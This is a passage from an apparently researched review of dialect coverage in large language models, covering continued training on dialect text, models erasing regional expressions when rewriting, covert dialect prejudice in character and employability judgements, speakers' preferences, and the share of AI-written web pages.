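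*Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Khan, Saidani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports average gains of 1.2 to 4.5 points on Québec French for three models trained on about 87 million tokens. These gains are hard to trust. The study gives the chat version of CroissantLLM a starting score of 32.8 on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The 2026 study, which compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, gives CroissantLLM 89.2 on the same kind of test. The earlier models probably had trouble following the answer format, and some of their gains may have come from following it better.

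### Continued training on other varieties

For DiaLLM, Painter and colleagues trained three models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, which includes speech and writing from 18 places such as India, Nigeria and Jamaica. They updated all the weights rather than using LoRA. The next table shows how this affected the models' scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on a version of GLUE that a program had rewritten in AAE.

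| Model | Standard English, before → after | AAE, before → after | Gap, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 59.1 | 56.1 → 50.3 | 12.3 → 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 → 46.6 | 43.2 → 38.8 | 9.7 → 7.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 → 50.6 | 52.8 → 42.3 | 10.0 → 8.3 |

The gap narrowed in all three models, but only because their scores fell more in standard English than in AAE. The training text was not AAE, and results improved on some tasks in the varieties it covered. Qwen's score for judging the sentiment of British, Indian and Australian text rose from 86.1 to 89.9, while Llama's barely changed and Gemma's fell by 3 points.

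Ordinary instruction training then repaired some of the damage. Qwen scored 65.6 on the AAE tasks, slightly above its 64.0 on the standard ones. Painter and colleagues report no model that had the instruction training without the dialect text first, so we can't tell whether the dialect text contributed to this result.

The models' scores improved, but the way they wrote did not change. Their answers contained almost no Indian English features, such as "I am understanding", after either continued training or ordinary instruction training. These features became common only when Painter and colleagues trained the models on example answers that a program had rewritten in Indian English. Exposure to a variety can therefore change what a model understands while its answers stay standard. Robinson and colleagues found that post-training can even push models further towards the formal standard in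 Arabic, and counting pretraining text would not reveal this effect.

Much larger amounts of text seem to help more. For *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) continued training a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 98.6 billion words, including Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They kept standard Arabic, English and French in the mix so that the model would not get worse at them. Because so little dialect text was available, they had a larger model translate 5.5 million English educational texts into each dialect and write stories, reviews and conversations. NileChat did better than Arabic-capable models of similar size and about as well as larger ones.

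Some of that advantage may come from the tests. El Mekki and colleagues used the same larger model to translate two of the Egyptian tests, so their model had been trained on the kind of Egyptian it was tested on. The translated educational texts were also only partly in dialect, because the translating model kept many scientific terms in standard Arabic. On a scale from 0 (standard) to 1 (fully dialectal), they averaged 0.45 for Egyptian and 0.32 for Moroccan.

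Evidence from Moroccan Arabic suggests that dialect text can make up for a model's smaller size. According to *GemMaroc* (2025), a Qwen model with half a billion weights, trained on a varied collection of Moroccan web text, beat a model four times its size by nearly 10 per cent when people judged the answers. The larger model had learned Moroccan from instructions and example answers, many of them translated or machine-written. The two models also started from different base models, so the web text may not explain the whole difference.

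### Help from the standard, or competition with it

The main argument against the simple account, in which only a dialect's own text matters, is that a model also learns much of the dialect from standard text. A model trained on Standard English text about mortgages does not need to learn about mortgages again in AAE. Researchers call this transfer, and the correlations with shared vocabulary are good evidence for it. If so, cutting standard text to raise a dialect's share could leave dialect speakers worse off.

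But standard text might also make a model worse at the dialect, because the model has a limited number of weights and every training sentence with "She is" makes "She a teacher" a little less probable. Both effects can occur at once, so it is useful to ask which is stronger.

An experiment that swaps dialect text for standard text cannot answer this, because it changes both amounts together. The amounts have to vary separately, as in these hypothetical corpora:

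| Model | Standard text | Dialect text | Dialect share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 billion tokens | 100 million tokens | 1% |
| B | 20 billion tokens | 100 million tokens | 0.5% |
| C | 10 billion tokens | 200 million tokens | 2% |

Models A and B were trained on the same dialect text, but B's training data includes enough extra standard text to halve the dialect's share. If B does better than A on dialect questions, the extra standard text helps more than it hurts by crowding out the dialect, and if B does worse, the reverse is true. The difference between A and C shows the effect of adding dialect text.

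The existing evidence is indirect. In the Québec experiments, replacing half of the dialect text with standard French left the score for regional expressions unchanged, so there was no sign at that scale of standard text crowding out dialect. Kantharuban and colleagues did find signs of crowding out in speech recognition. They gave two systems extra training on recordings of people reading aloud in Bengali, Georgian and Tamil, languages whose written standard differs a lot from everyday speech. Nearly all the improvement was in recognizing read speech, and in some cases recognition of conversation got worse. However, the extra training was a short final stage with only scripted speech, and a model that hears both scripted speech and conversation throughout its training may not have the same problem.

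### Models trained from scratch

To settle the question, researchers would have to train models from scratch and vary only the dialect text. Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) came closest with *BERnaT*, for which they pretrained Basque models on standard text, "diverse" text, or both. The standard corpus had 1.22 billion words, while the diverse one had 188 million words of social media posts and 21 million words from books, many of them written before Basque had a standard form. The models are encoders, which classify text rather than write it.

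Adding the diverse text improved results on social media, dialect and historical texts without lowering them on standard ones. The benefit was larger when the models had few examples of the task to learn from. The models trained on both kinds of text still did worse on the non-standard tasks than on the standard ones.

The amount of non-standard text behind this improvement was small. An automatic classifier labelled an average of 14 per cent of the sentences in the social media documents and 73 per cent of those in the books as non-standard. If the same rates hold for words, the diverse corpus added about 42 million non-standard words, or 3 per cent of the combined total.

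The combined corpus was also 17 per cent larger than the standard one, not counting a second, reordered copy of the social media posts that the researchers included. More text of any kind might have helped a little, but probably not mainly on non-standard tasks. The effect of dialect is harder to separate from that of informality, because social media posts contain slang and mixed languages as well as dialect.

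The Basque study also found that smaller models did best when they specialised in either standard or diverse text, while larger ones did best with both. This would be expected if the varieties crowd each other out in a small model but both fit in a large one. Crowding out would then matter less for the largest current models, although even the largest encoders in the study are probably tiny by comparison.

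*Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition* (2024) compares models pretrained on different recordings but given the same later training. It reports that adding dialect speech to the pretraining recordings reduced errors in Egyptian by about 4 percentage points without worsening recognition of Modern Standard Arabic. There was no clear benefit for Moroccan. The recordings included much more Egyptian than Moroccan, so this result fits the explanation that the gap depends on the amount of training data. Moroccan is also further from the standard, but that should have made recordings in the dialect more useful.

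No published study of a model that writes text seems to have isolated the dialect share in this way. A good one would take these steps:

1. Collect dialect and standard text on the same subjects and in the same registers, so that the dialect half isn't mostly song lyrics.
2. Fix the tokenizer, the size of the model and the total number of tokens.
3. Train models in which the dialect makes up, say, 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent of the text.
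4. Train a second group with a fixed amount of dialect text and increasing amounts of standard text.
5. Give every model the same post-training, and test it before and after with questions that native speakers have written in both varieties.

If the amount of training text explains the gap, the gap in the first group should shrink steadily as the dialect's share of the text rises. If most of the improvement comes from transfer from the standard variety, it should level off early for a dialect close to its standard, such as AAE, and continue for longer for a more distant one, such as Moroccan Arabic.

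At least for small models, finding the text is a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. One per cent of a 10-billion-token corpus is 100 million tokens, and most of the AAE that researchers can easily collect consists of tweets and lyrics. The roughly 400,000 conversations that Oh and colleagues generated could supply text for nine national varieties of English, but a model trained on them would learn another model's version of each variety. The experiment would also need models of several sizes, because in Basque the best mixture depended on model size.

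## Which variety models write in and how they judge dialect writers

A model that answers dialect questions correctly can still treat dialect writers differently. It may reply in American English to a letter in Jamaican English, replace a writer's usual expressions when polishing an email, or rate an applicant lower for writing in dialect. Adding more dialect text to the training corpus would not necessarily change any of this.

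### Replies to ten kinds of English

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They collected about 50 informal messages, including letters, text messages and Reddit posts, in each of ten varieties of English and had GPT-3.5 answer them. They also counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The half in the table comes from averaging two reviewers' counts.

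| Variety | Kept | Features in replies | Features in messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 78% | 230 | 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 | 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 | 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 | 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 | 26 |
| AAE | 3% | 2 | 63 |
| Scottish | 3% | 1 | 37 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1 | 40 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1 | 51 |

The British figure is misleading, because eight of the nine British features that survived are also normal in American English. British spelling is a better indicator. It appeared in 45 per cent of the British messages but only about 5 per cent of the replies. In the eight non-standard varieties, most of the features that survived were words GPT-3.5 repeated from the message, such as "nyama choma", a Kenyan dish of grilled meat.

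Model responses kept more features of the varieties with more potential speakers, and Fleisig and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text may be the reason. The evidence for this is thin, because responses kept only 26.5 features in total from the three varieties with the highest rates, and the speaker estimates are mostly whole national populations, although many people in India speak no English.

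Newer models have similar habits, judging by Painter and colleagues' results for Indian English and Nayeem and Rafiei's for American English.

Fleisig and colleagues then had native speakers rate replies to messages in their own variety, with at least 11 raters per variety. On average, the raters found GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the eight non-standard varieties 19 per cent more stereotyping, 25 per cent more demeaning and 15 per cent more condescending than its replies to standard American and British English, and rated the model's comprehension 9 per cent lower. On stereotyping, however, AAE speakers gave no worse ratings than speakers of the standard varieties.

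Each group rated only its own variety, so some of these gaps may reflect stricter raters or different kinds of messages. For example, Jamaican speakers read replies to personal letters, while Americans read replies to Reddit posts.

The evidence on the effect of imitation is stronger, because the same people rated replies with and without it. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to match the style of the message, ratings for comprehension fell by 6 per cent and ratings for stereotyping rose by 9 per cent. GPT-4's imitations were rated 10 per cent higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension, but also 18 per cent higher for stereotyping. The increase in stereotyping was larger for the standard varieties (39 per cent) than for the others (14 per cent), so the gap between them narrowed mainly because the replies to standard speakers got worse. One Singaporean called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a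 reply "slightly cringeworthy". Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with the instruction to imitate, so its ordinary replies may have been better.

### What rewriting removes

Dialect writers have little reason to expect a model to reply in their dialect, since an American who gets a letter from Glasgow doesn't normally answer in Scottish English. It's more reasonable for them to expect a model to keep their wording when they ask for help with their own text.

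Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, had five open models rewrite 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles written in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. Each model rewrote every text under three instructions, which produced 22,350 rewrites. A program then searched for 108 "cultural markers", or words, polite phrases and grammatical patterns typical of the three non-American varieties.

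The main measure is the identity erasure rate, the share of a text's markers that disappear:

erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the rewrite) ÷ markers in the original

"Kindly do the needful & revert back" has three markers. If the rewrite keeps only "revert back", the erasure rate is 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent.

Navneet and colleagues report an average rate of 10.26 per cent, but this figure greatly understates the loss. The collection contained only 624 markers, so at least 866 of the 1,490 texts had none. They state that they left such texts out of the calculation, yet the sample sizes they report for each model include all 1,490. They therefore seem to have counted texts without markers as having zero loss.

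The paper also counts the markers directly, which avoids this problem. When instructed to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct", the five models removed 1,657 of a possible 3,120 markers, or 53 per cent. They removed 72 per cent of the polite phrases (changing "Respected sir" to "Hello", for example), 56 per cent of the grammatical patterns and 37 per cent of the vocabulary.

It is debatable whether this is a fault, since the user asked for a change. An engineer in Pune writing to a client in Chicago may be glad to lose "do the needful", which many Americans don't know. But in an email to a senior colleague in Delhi, "kindly" and "respected sir" are already professional, and "Hello" may sound rude. The instruction didn't specify the reader, and the models in effect wrote for a Western one, whereas a good human editor would have asked who the email was for.

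Removing these expressions is much easier to call a fault when the user has asked to keep them, because the model has then failed to follow instructions, whatever one thinks of the standard. When a third instruction told the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions", the average erasure rate fell by only 29 per cent. If the direct count fell by the same proportion, the models still removed about 38 per cent of the markers. A request for better "clarity & grammar" reduced the average rate by just 19 per cent, so the word "professional" explains only part of the original loss.

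The differences between models are harder to interpret. With the "professional" instruction, Qwen3-8B had the lowest average erasure rate (3.5 per cent), but its rewrites were also the least similar in meaning to the originals. This may be because Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers. If the rewrites included that reasoning, they would have quoted the original markers while adding a lot of unrelated text. All five models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger ones may be better at following the instruction to preserve expressions.

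### Why "delve" matters for dialect

Research on the word "delve" suggests that models write standard English only partly because they were trained on so much of it.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts without an obvious reason:

1. Find words that were significantly more frequent in 2024 than in 2020.
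2. Discard those with an explanation in science or world events, such as "omicron", and stop at 50 words.
3. Have GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 10,000 abstracts from 2020, and keep only the words that it used significantly more often than the original authors.

This left 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores". GPT-3.5 used them far more often than writers did in scientific abstracts, news or Wikipedia, all likely kinds of training text. The exact training data is secret, but it would have to be very different from these sources to explain the overuse.

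One popular theory was that ChatGPT picked up "delve" from Nigerian English, through workers in Nigeria who helped train it. Juzek and Ward found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any national variety. But the collection they used has only about a million words for most varieties, which is too few to rule the theory out, because a rare word might appear once or twice in each by chance.

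They also compared Llama 2 before and after post-training, measuring each model's average uncertainty on the human abstracts and on GPT-3.5's versions.

| | Human abstracts | GPT-3.5's abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 before post-training | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2 after post-training | 1.051 | 0.886 |

Before post-training, the two kinds of abstract were about equally predictable to the model, but afterwards GPT-3.5's were clearly more predictable. Post-training therefore seems to push models towards a shared style, though the abstracts differ in more than these 21 words. Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer abstracts that contain the words. Such a preference would explain how human feedback spreads them, but the result was inconclusive.

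The preference for standard English could have a similar origin. If the judges or reward models used in post-training favour standard answers, as Mire and colleagues' results suggest for AAE, a model could learn to avoid a dialect it can write. Unlike "delve", standard English is also overwhelmingly common in the pretraining text, so both stages probably contribute. Adding dialect text to pretraining would then change the model's replies only if post-training did not suppress the dialect.

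### Judging the writer by the dialect

Psychologists have long used matched-guise tests to study attitudes to language. In the original version, listeners hear recordings of one person speaking in two languages or dialects and describe each speaker, without knowing that both are the same person. Since the person and the content stay the same, a difference in the descriptions suggests that listeners are reacting to the language or dialect.

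Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the test for language models. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with translations into SAE, as well as a second set of tweets that did not match in meaning. For each matched pair, the method works like this:

1. Put the AAE tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be".
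2. Record the probability that the model gives to each of a list of adjectives as the next word.
3. Do the same with the SAE tweet.
4. For each adjective, take the logarithm of the AAE probability divided by the SAE probability, and average over many tweets and sentences.

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.4 per cent after the AAE tweet and 0.2 per cent after the SAE one. The ratio is 2, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 0.69, so the model associates "lazy" more with the AAE writer. A score of zero would mean the two probabilities were equal.

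The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most with AAE writers were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call associations with the dialect covert and associations with the named group overt. They found that overt associations were much more positive in GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, than in GPT-3, but covert associations did not differ significantly.

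The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models associated AAE writers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they favoured conviction 68.7 per cent of the time for AAE and 62.1 per cent for SAE. For defendants guilty of murder, they favoured the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7 per cent of the time for AAE and 22.8 per cent for SAE.

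These percentages are weak evidence of how a model would decide a real case, because the task is artificial. The models convicted most SAE defendants too, on the basis of an unrelated tweet. The important finding is that dialect shifted the result in a consistent direction.

Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people since 1933. But the two were measured differently, since the human studies asked people openly about a named group, while the models completed sentences about the writer of a tweet. People might also give harsher descriptions if they judged the same tweets without being told the writer's race.

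### German dialects

The same pattern appears in German, where dialect is less closely tied to race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated the passages into Standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

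In one task, a model read descriptions of a dialect writer and a standard writer and assigned each of ten adjectives to one of them. Five adjectives expressed a trait that Germans commonly associate with dialect speakers, such as being uneducated, and five expressed its opposite. The score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite, minus 1. If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" words and one "educated" word, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1, or 0.6.

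When GPT-5 Mini saw passages in dialect, it gave every word related to "uneducated" to the dialect writer, for a score of 1.0. In a second task, the models had to recommend, for example, which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farm worker. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for education, meaning that about 95 per cent of its choices followed the stereotype.

These scores measure how consistent the preference is, not how strong. The models had to give each word or job to one of two writers whose passages had the same content, so even a slight lean towards the stereotype could produce a score near 1 if it appeared every time. Linking some of these traits to dialect writers is also less clearly prejudiced than linking others. Dialect speakers in Germany are more common in rural areas, so "rural" may be a reasonable guess about the writer, while "careless" is not.

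### Judging two writers side by side

Employers often use models to rank applicants, so it matters whether dialect bias gets worse when models compare people directly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three models and the 2,019 matched pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, and saw the two tweets in each pair either separately or together.

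The study measures the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference in scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If SAE tweets score 0.3 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, d is 0.5, which researchers usually call a medium effect. When DeepSeek-V3 received both tweets at once, the number of traits with d above 0.5 rose from 8 to 11 out of 12, and the average effect size grew by 52 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini also showed larger gaps on most traits, although presenting the tweets together had a weaker effect on other versions of Llama.

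A comparison unsurprisingly brings out the difference in dialect, because there is almost nothing else to compare. Two real job applications differ in experience, qualifications and much else, so dialect could affect the ranking less. A better test would give the dialect writer slightly stronger qualifications and measure how large that advantage must be before the model ranks that writer first.

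The size of the gap also depends on the trait. When the models rated tweets separately, the gap was largest for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and smallest for determination. Crowd workers wrote the SAE versions of these tweets and probably tidied the spelling and punctuation, so some of the gap may reflect untidy text rather than dialect. Untidiness explains the gap for intelligence less well, since the two tweets express the same thought.

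Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the score it gave the SAE version. When the model rated tweets separately, the training reduced the gap for about half the traits and increased it for several others. When it rated them together, the gap grew for eight of the 12 traits. Training a model to give equal scores in one setting evidently doesn't teach it to ignore dialect in general.

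### Prejudice or unfamiliarity

These results could have two causes. A model might have learned stereotypes from what people write about dialect speakers, including jokes and parodies. Or it might have been trained on so little text by dialect speakers that their writing is unfamiliar, and it rates writers lower when their text is unfamiliar. Adding more dialect text to the corpus should help with unfamiliarity, but it would do less about stereotypes if the insulting text stayed in.

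The strongest evidence of stereotypes about dialect writers comes from prompts that contain no dialect. Bui and colleagues repeated their tests, replacing the dialect passages with short descriptions such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". The bias was usually larger than with real dialect text, and unfamiliar spelling can't explain it because the descriptions had none.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the tweets as AAE and SAE increased the gap for two of their three models in side-by-side ratings. Hofmann and colleagues may have found positive associations when they named the group because they named a race, whereas Bui and colleagues named a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, and probably much less on how models describe dialects.

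Bui and colleagues also compared each standard passage with a copy in which about half the words had typos or other errors. The models judged the writers of these copies less harshly than dialect writers on every trait except friendliness. This control is imperfect, because the copies may have been less surprising to the models than the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE better but had stronger covert stereotypes, which is the opposite of what unfamiliarity alone would produce.

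*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) makes the best case for unfamiliarity as the cause of dialect bias. It tested ten open models on 260 sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, using adjectives that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The higher a variety's perplexity, the more strongly models tended to associate it with negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. But the correlation uses only four data points, one per variety, so a value this high would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

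The averages for negative adjectives are also misleading on their own, because some dialects raised the probability of positive adjectives as well. Subtracting the average change for positive adjectives from the change for negative ones accounts for this. In the table, a figure above zero means the models judged the writer more harshly than an SAE writer.

| Role | AAE | Nigerian Pidgin | Nigerian Standard English |
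| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Neighbour | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Roommate | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

On this measure, the models were much harsher on AAE than on Pidgin, although both had high perplexity (243 and 195, compared with 71 for SAE). Perplexity alone does not explain how harshly a model judges a variety. The adjectives also differed. Pidgin made "corrupt" 68 per cent more likely for tenants and "foreign" 135 per cent more likely for neighbours, while AAE made "shady" 74 per cent more likely for neighbours. "Corrupt" looks like a stereotype about Nigerians, though "foreign" may be a fair guess about someone who writes Nigerian Pidgin.

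The table also contradicts Abdullah and Orji's conclusion that models penalise Nigerian Standard English when the writer would be a neighbour or roommate. They reached this conclusion by averaging the changes for positive and negative adjectives together. The average is below zero mainly because the models used fewer negative adjectives, which is good for the writer.

It is less clear why Nigerian Standard English did so well. Abdullah and Orji attribute this to its prestige. However, a language model wrote both Nigerian versions, while people wrote the AAE and SAE ones. Machine-written text tends to be tidy and predictable, and the Nigerian Standard English had a perplexity of 46, well below that of SAE. In Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Orji argues that any difference in the responses "has to come from the dialect and nothing else", but that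 would be true only if all four versions had the same kind of author.

The individual scores may also be unreliable, because when Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial ones about liking red or blue, the scores moved almost as much. The results for AAE are more convincing because all ten models used more negative adjectives for roommates who wrote in AAE. However, all three AAE studies took their matched tweets from the same collection, so any flaw in its translations would affect all of them.

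Unfamiliarity may contribute, but learned stereotypes explain more of the evidence. The two causes can also reinforce each other. Deas and colleagues found that many of the apparent AAE texts in C4 were song lyrics, advertising or exaggerated imitations. A model trained on little everyday AAE has few examples to offset the imitations, so adding ordinary writing by AAE speakers might reduce the stereotypes as well as the unfamiliarity.

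### What speakers want from a chatbot

None of this shows that dialect speakers want a model to write in their dialect. Most of the evidence from the available studies of AAE speakers suggests that they don't, at least for written replies.

Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, had language models translate a chatbot's side of 100 conversations into light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who regularly use AAE rated the results. The standard version scored best on every quality, by especially large margins for trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role. Ratings generally fell as the AAE became heavier.

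By contrast, eight students who rated spoken versions preferred an African American voice to a standard American one. They rated that voice highest with standard wording, although light AAE also scored better than the fully standard version on warmth and similarity to the listener. The samples were tiny, but the results suggest that people may welcome a familiar voice without wanting a chatbot to write in dialect.

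The models' poor imitation of AAE probably explains some of the dislike. The heavy AAE had more than three respelled pronunciations per turn, and raters said that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompt specified a middle-aged woman.

The results of a much larger experiment also favoured the standard. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) had 498 AAE speakers watch two short videos and answer difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a watch. A simulated assistant offered suggestions in AAE for one video and SAE for the other. Participants accepted more suggestions from the SAE assistant, trusted it more and preferred it overall. A group of 487 queer slang speakers also relied more on the SAE assistant, but they had no significant preference between the two and felt a stronger personal connection with the one that used slang.

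The setting may matter as much as the dialect. People may expect a source of facts to use the standard, as when it answers a factual question about a watch. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans about situations including customer service, email and text messages. More of them wanted either standard English or an option to choose the dialect than wanted the system to use AAE automatically. They preferred the standard for email but were more open to AAE in casual situations, and they were more willing to let a system detect their dialect when it was completing a text message.

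Sandoval and colleagues also found that models can write convincing AAE. They gave three models a few real examples to follow, and 228 Black Americans rated the output about as authentic as transcripts of Black speakers and did not generally find it mocking or offensive. Poor imitation is therefore unlikely to be the only reason respondents in that survey preferred standard English.

### Whether a standard default is a wrong

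One can object to a standard default without claiming that everyone wants replies in dialect. Smith and colleagues argue that treating one group's variety as neutral makes the others seem like departures from it. A standard default also means that speakers of other varieties always have to change a setting to get their own, while SAE speakers never do. Current preferences may be poor evidence of what is fair. Someone who has learned that people lose work because they speak AAE has good reason to want a machine to avoid it, and Finch and colleagues suggest that people may just be used to technology that uses the standard.

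The defence of models writing in the standard is that people who speak differently already share it as a written convention. A dialect speaker who reads a newspaper in Standard English doesn't usually take it as a comment on their own speech. To imitate a user's dialect automatically, a model also has to guess who the user is from a few words, and a wrong guess can be insulting. Even a correct guess may feel like appropriation, a risk that Basoah and colleagues discuss. The linguists in Oh and colleagues' study also opposed full mirroring of a user's dialect. It would be odd to override what speakers say they want on the grounds that they would want something else in a fairer society.

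The defence is stronger for a model's replies, provided that users can easily choose another variety and the model then writes it well. Even then, it supports answering a Nigerian lawyer in the standard English that Nigerian lawyers write, not necessarily in American English. It doesn't justify removing "kindly" from an email after the writer has asked to keep it. Nor does it justify marking someone down for writing in dialect, because a shared convention for writing gives no reason to think that a person who departs from it is lazy or dishonest.

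## Whether model output makes standard varieties more common online

Smith and colleagues argue that model output strengthens the position of the standard. On the web, this would take a loop with four links:

1. Models write mostly in standard varieties.
2. People publish what the models write.
3. Developers train later models on the published text.
4. Readers adopt its forms and write less in other varieties.

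The first link is well established for dialects, since models usually reply in the standard variety even to people who write in dialect. Evidence for the other three links comes mostly from studies of whole languages, single words or simulated data, and those findings may not apply to dialects.

### A simple model of the loop

Some arithmetic shows how much the first three links could do without the fourth. Suppose that people write a share h of their new text in some variety, that models write a fraction a of all new text, and that each model uses the variety k times as often as its training text did. If each model trains on the latest round of text, then:

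new share = (1 − a) × h + a × k × previous share

The first term is the human contribution and the second is the models'. The share stops changing once it reaches (1 − a)h ÷ (1 − ak).

Suppose h is 10 per cent, a is 30 per cent and k is 0.2. People contribute 0.7 × 10, or 7 percentage points. The first model uses the variety in 2 per cent of its text, which adds 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 points. The variety's share falls from 10 to 7.6 per cent after one round and settles near 7.4 per cent. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the table shows what happens when a and k change.

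| Text written by models (a) | k | Share after one round | Share in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 0 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

The variety keeps its full share when k is 1. If k is 0.2, nearly all the loss comes in the first round unless models write most of the text, because people keep adding new text in the variety. Its share can't fall below (1 − a)h even if models never use it. A runaway decline could therefore happen only if people changed how they write or model text crowded out nearly all human text.

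The value of k is probably close to 1 for American English, because American English makes up a similar share of models' answers and of training corpora. It must be much lower for non-standard varieties, though the gap is smaller when a model polishes a draft that a person wrote in dialect, because rewriting removes only some of the dialect markers.

One cause of a low k is the way models choose words. If a model gives "She a teacher" a 10 per cent probability and "She is a teacher" 90 per cent, but always writes the more likely version, the AAE form never appears.

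Dialect's share of online text can fall without the amount of dialect text falling. Suppose people write 70 pages, seven of them in dialect, and models add 30 pages in the standard variety. Dialect's share falls from 10% to 7%, but developers can still collect the same seven pages. Models reduce the amount of dialect text only when they write something that a person would otherwise have written in dialect.

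### How much of the web models write

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl saved between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran Open Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, on every page and a second detector on the English ones. To correct for the detectors' mistakes, they estimated error rates from texts of known origin and from pages saved before 2022, when hardly anyone had published AI-written text. They concluded that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited.

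Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center used Open Pangram without such a correction on 10,000 English pages from July 2026, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Graphite, a search marketing firm, counted only articles and lists, by publication date. It sampled 55,400 English pages and used three detectors, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) instead classified whole sites.

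| Source | What it counts | Share by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with no English, August 2026 | 17.0% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
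| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% |
| *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* | Random sites, 2020 to 2025 | 4.3% |

Some of these figures differ because they measure different things. Most of the web is older than ChatGPT, so models' share of new pages is higher than their share of all pages. The 4.3 per cent figure is low partly because it includes sites from before ChatGPT, and partly because a site counts as model-written only if models wrote most of it.

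The gap between 10 and 32.8 per cent for English pages is harder to explain, because both studies used the same archive and the same main detector, a month apart. Missed pages alone would explain the gap only if Open Pangram missed about 70 per cent of AI-written pages. The definitions probably matter too. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages with signs of substantial AI editing, while Visokay and colleagues tried to include edited pages more generally. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which would raise their figure if the other study kept such pages.

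The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up over the same period, from 4.6 percentage points a year in the previous two years to 8.1. AI's share of all pages can keep rising while its share of new ones stays at half, because people wrote most of the older pages. But that doesn't explain why growth sped up, so AI text may be spreading on pages that aren't articles, such as shop listings.

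Graphite attributes the plateau to AI articles doing poorly in search results. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* found no sign that Bing ranked AI-written sites lower, and about 10 per cent of the sites Bing returned for a set of how-to questions were mostly AI-written.

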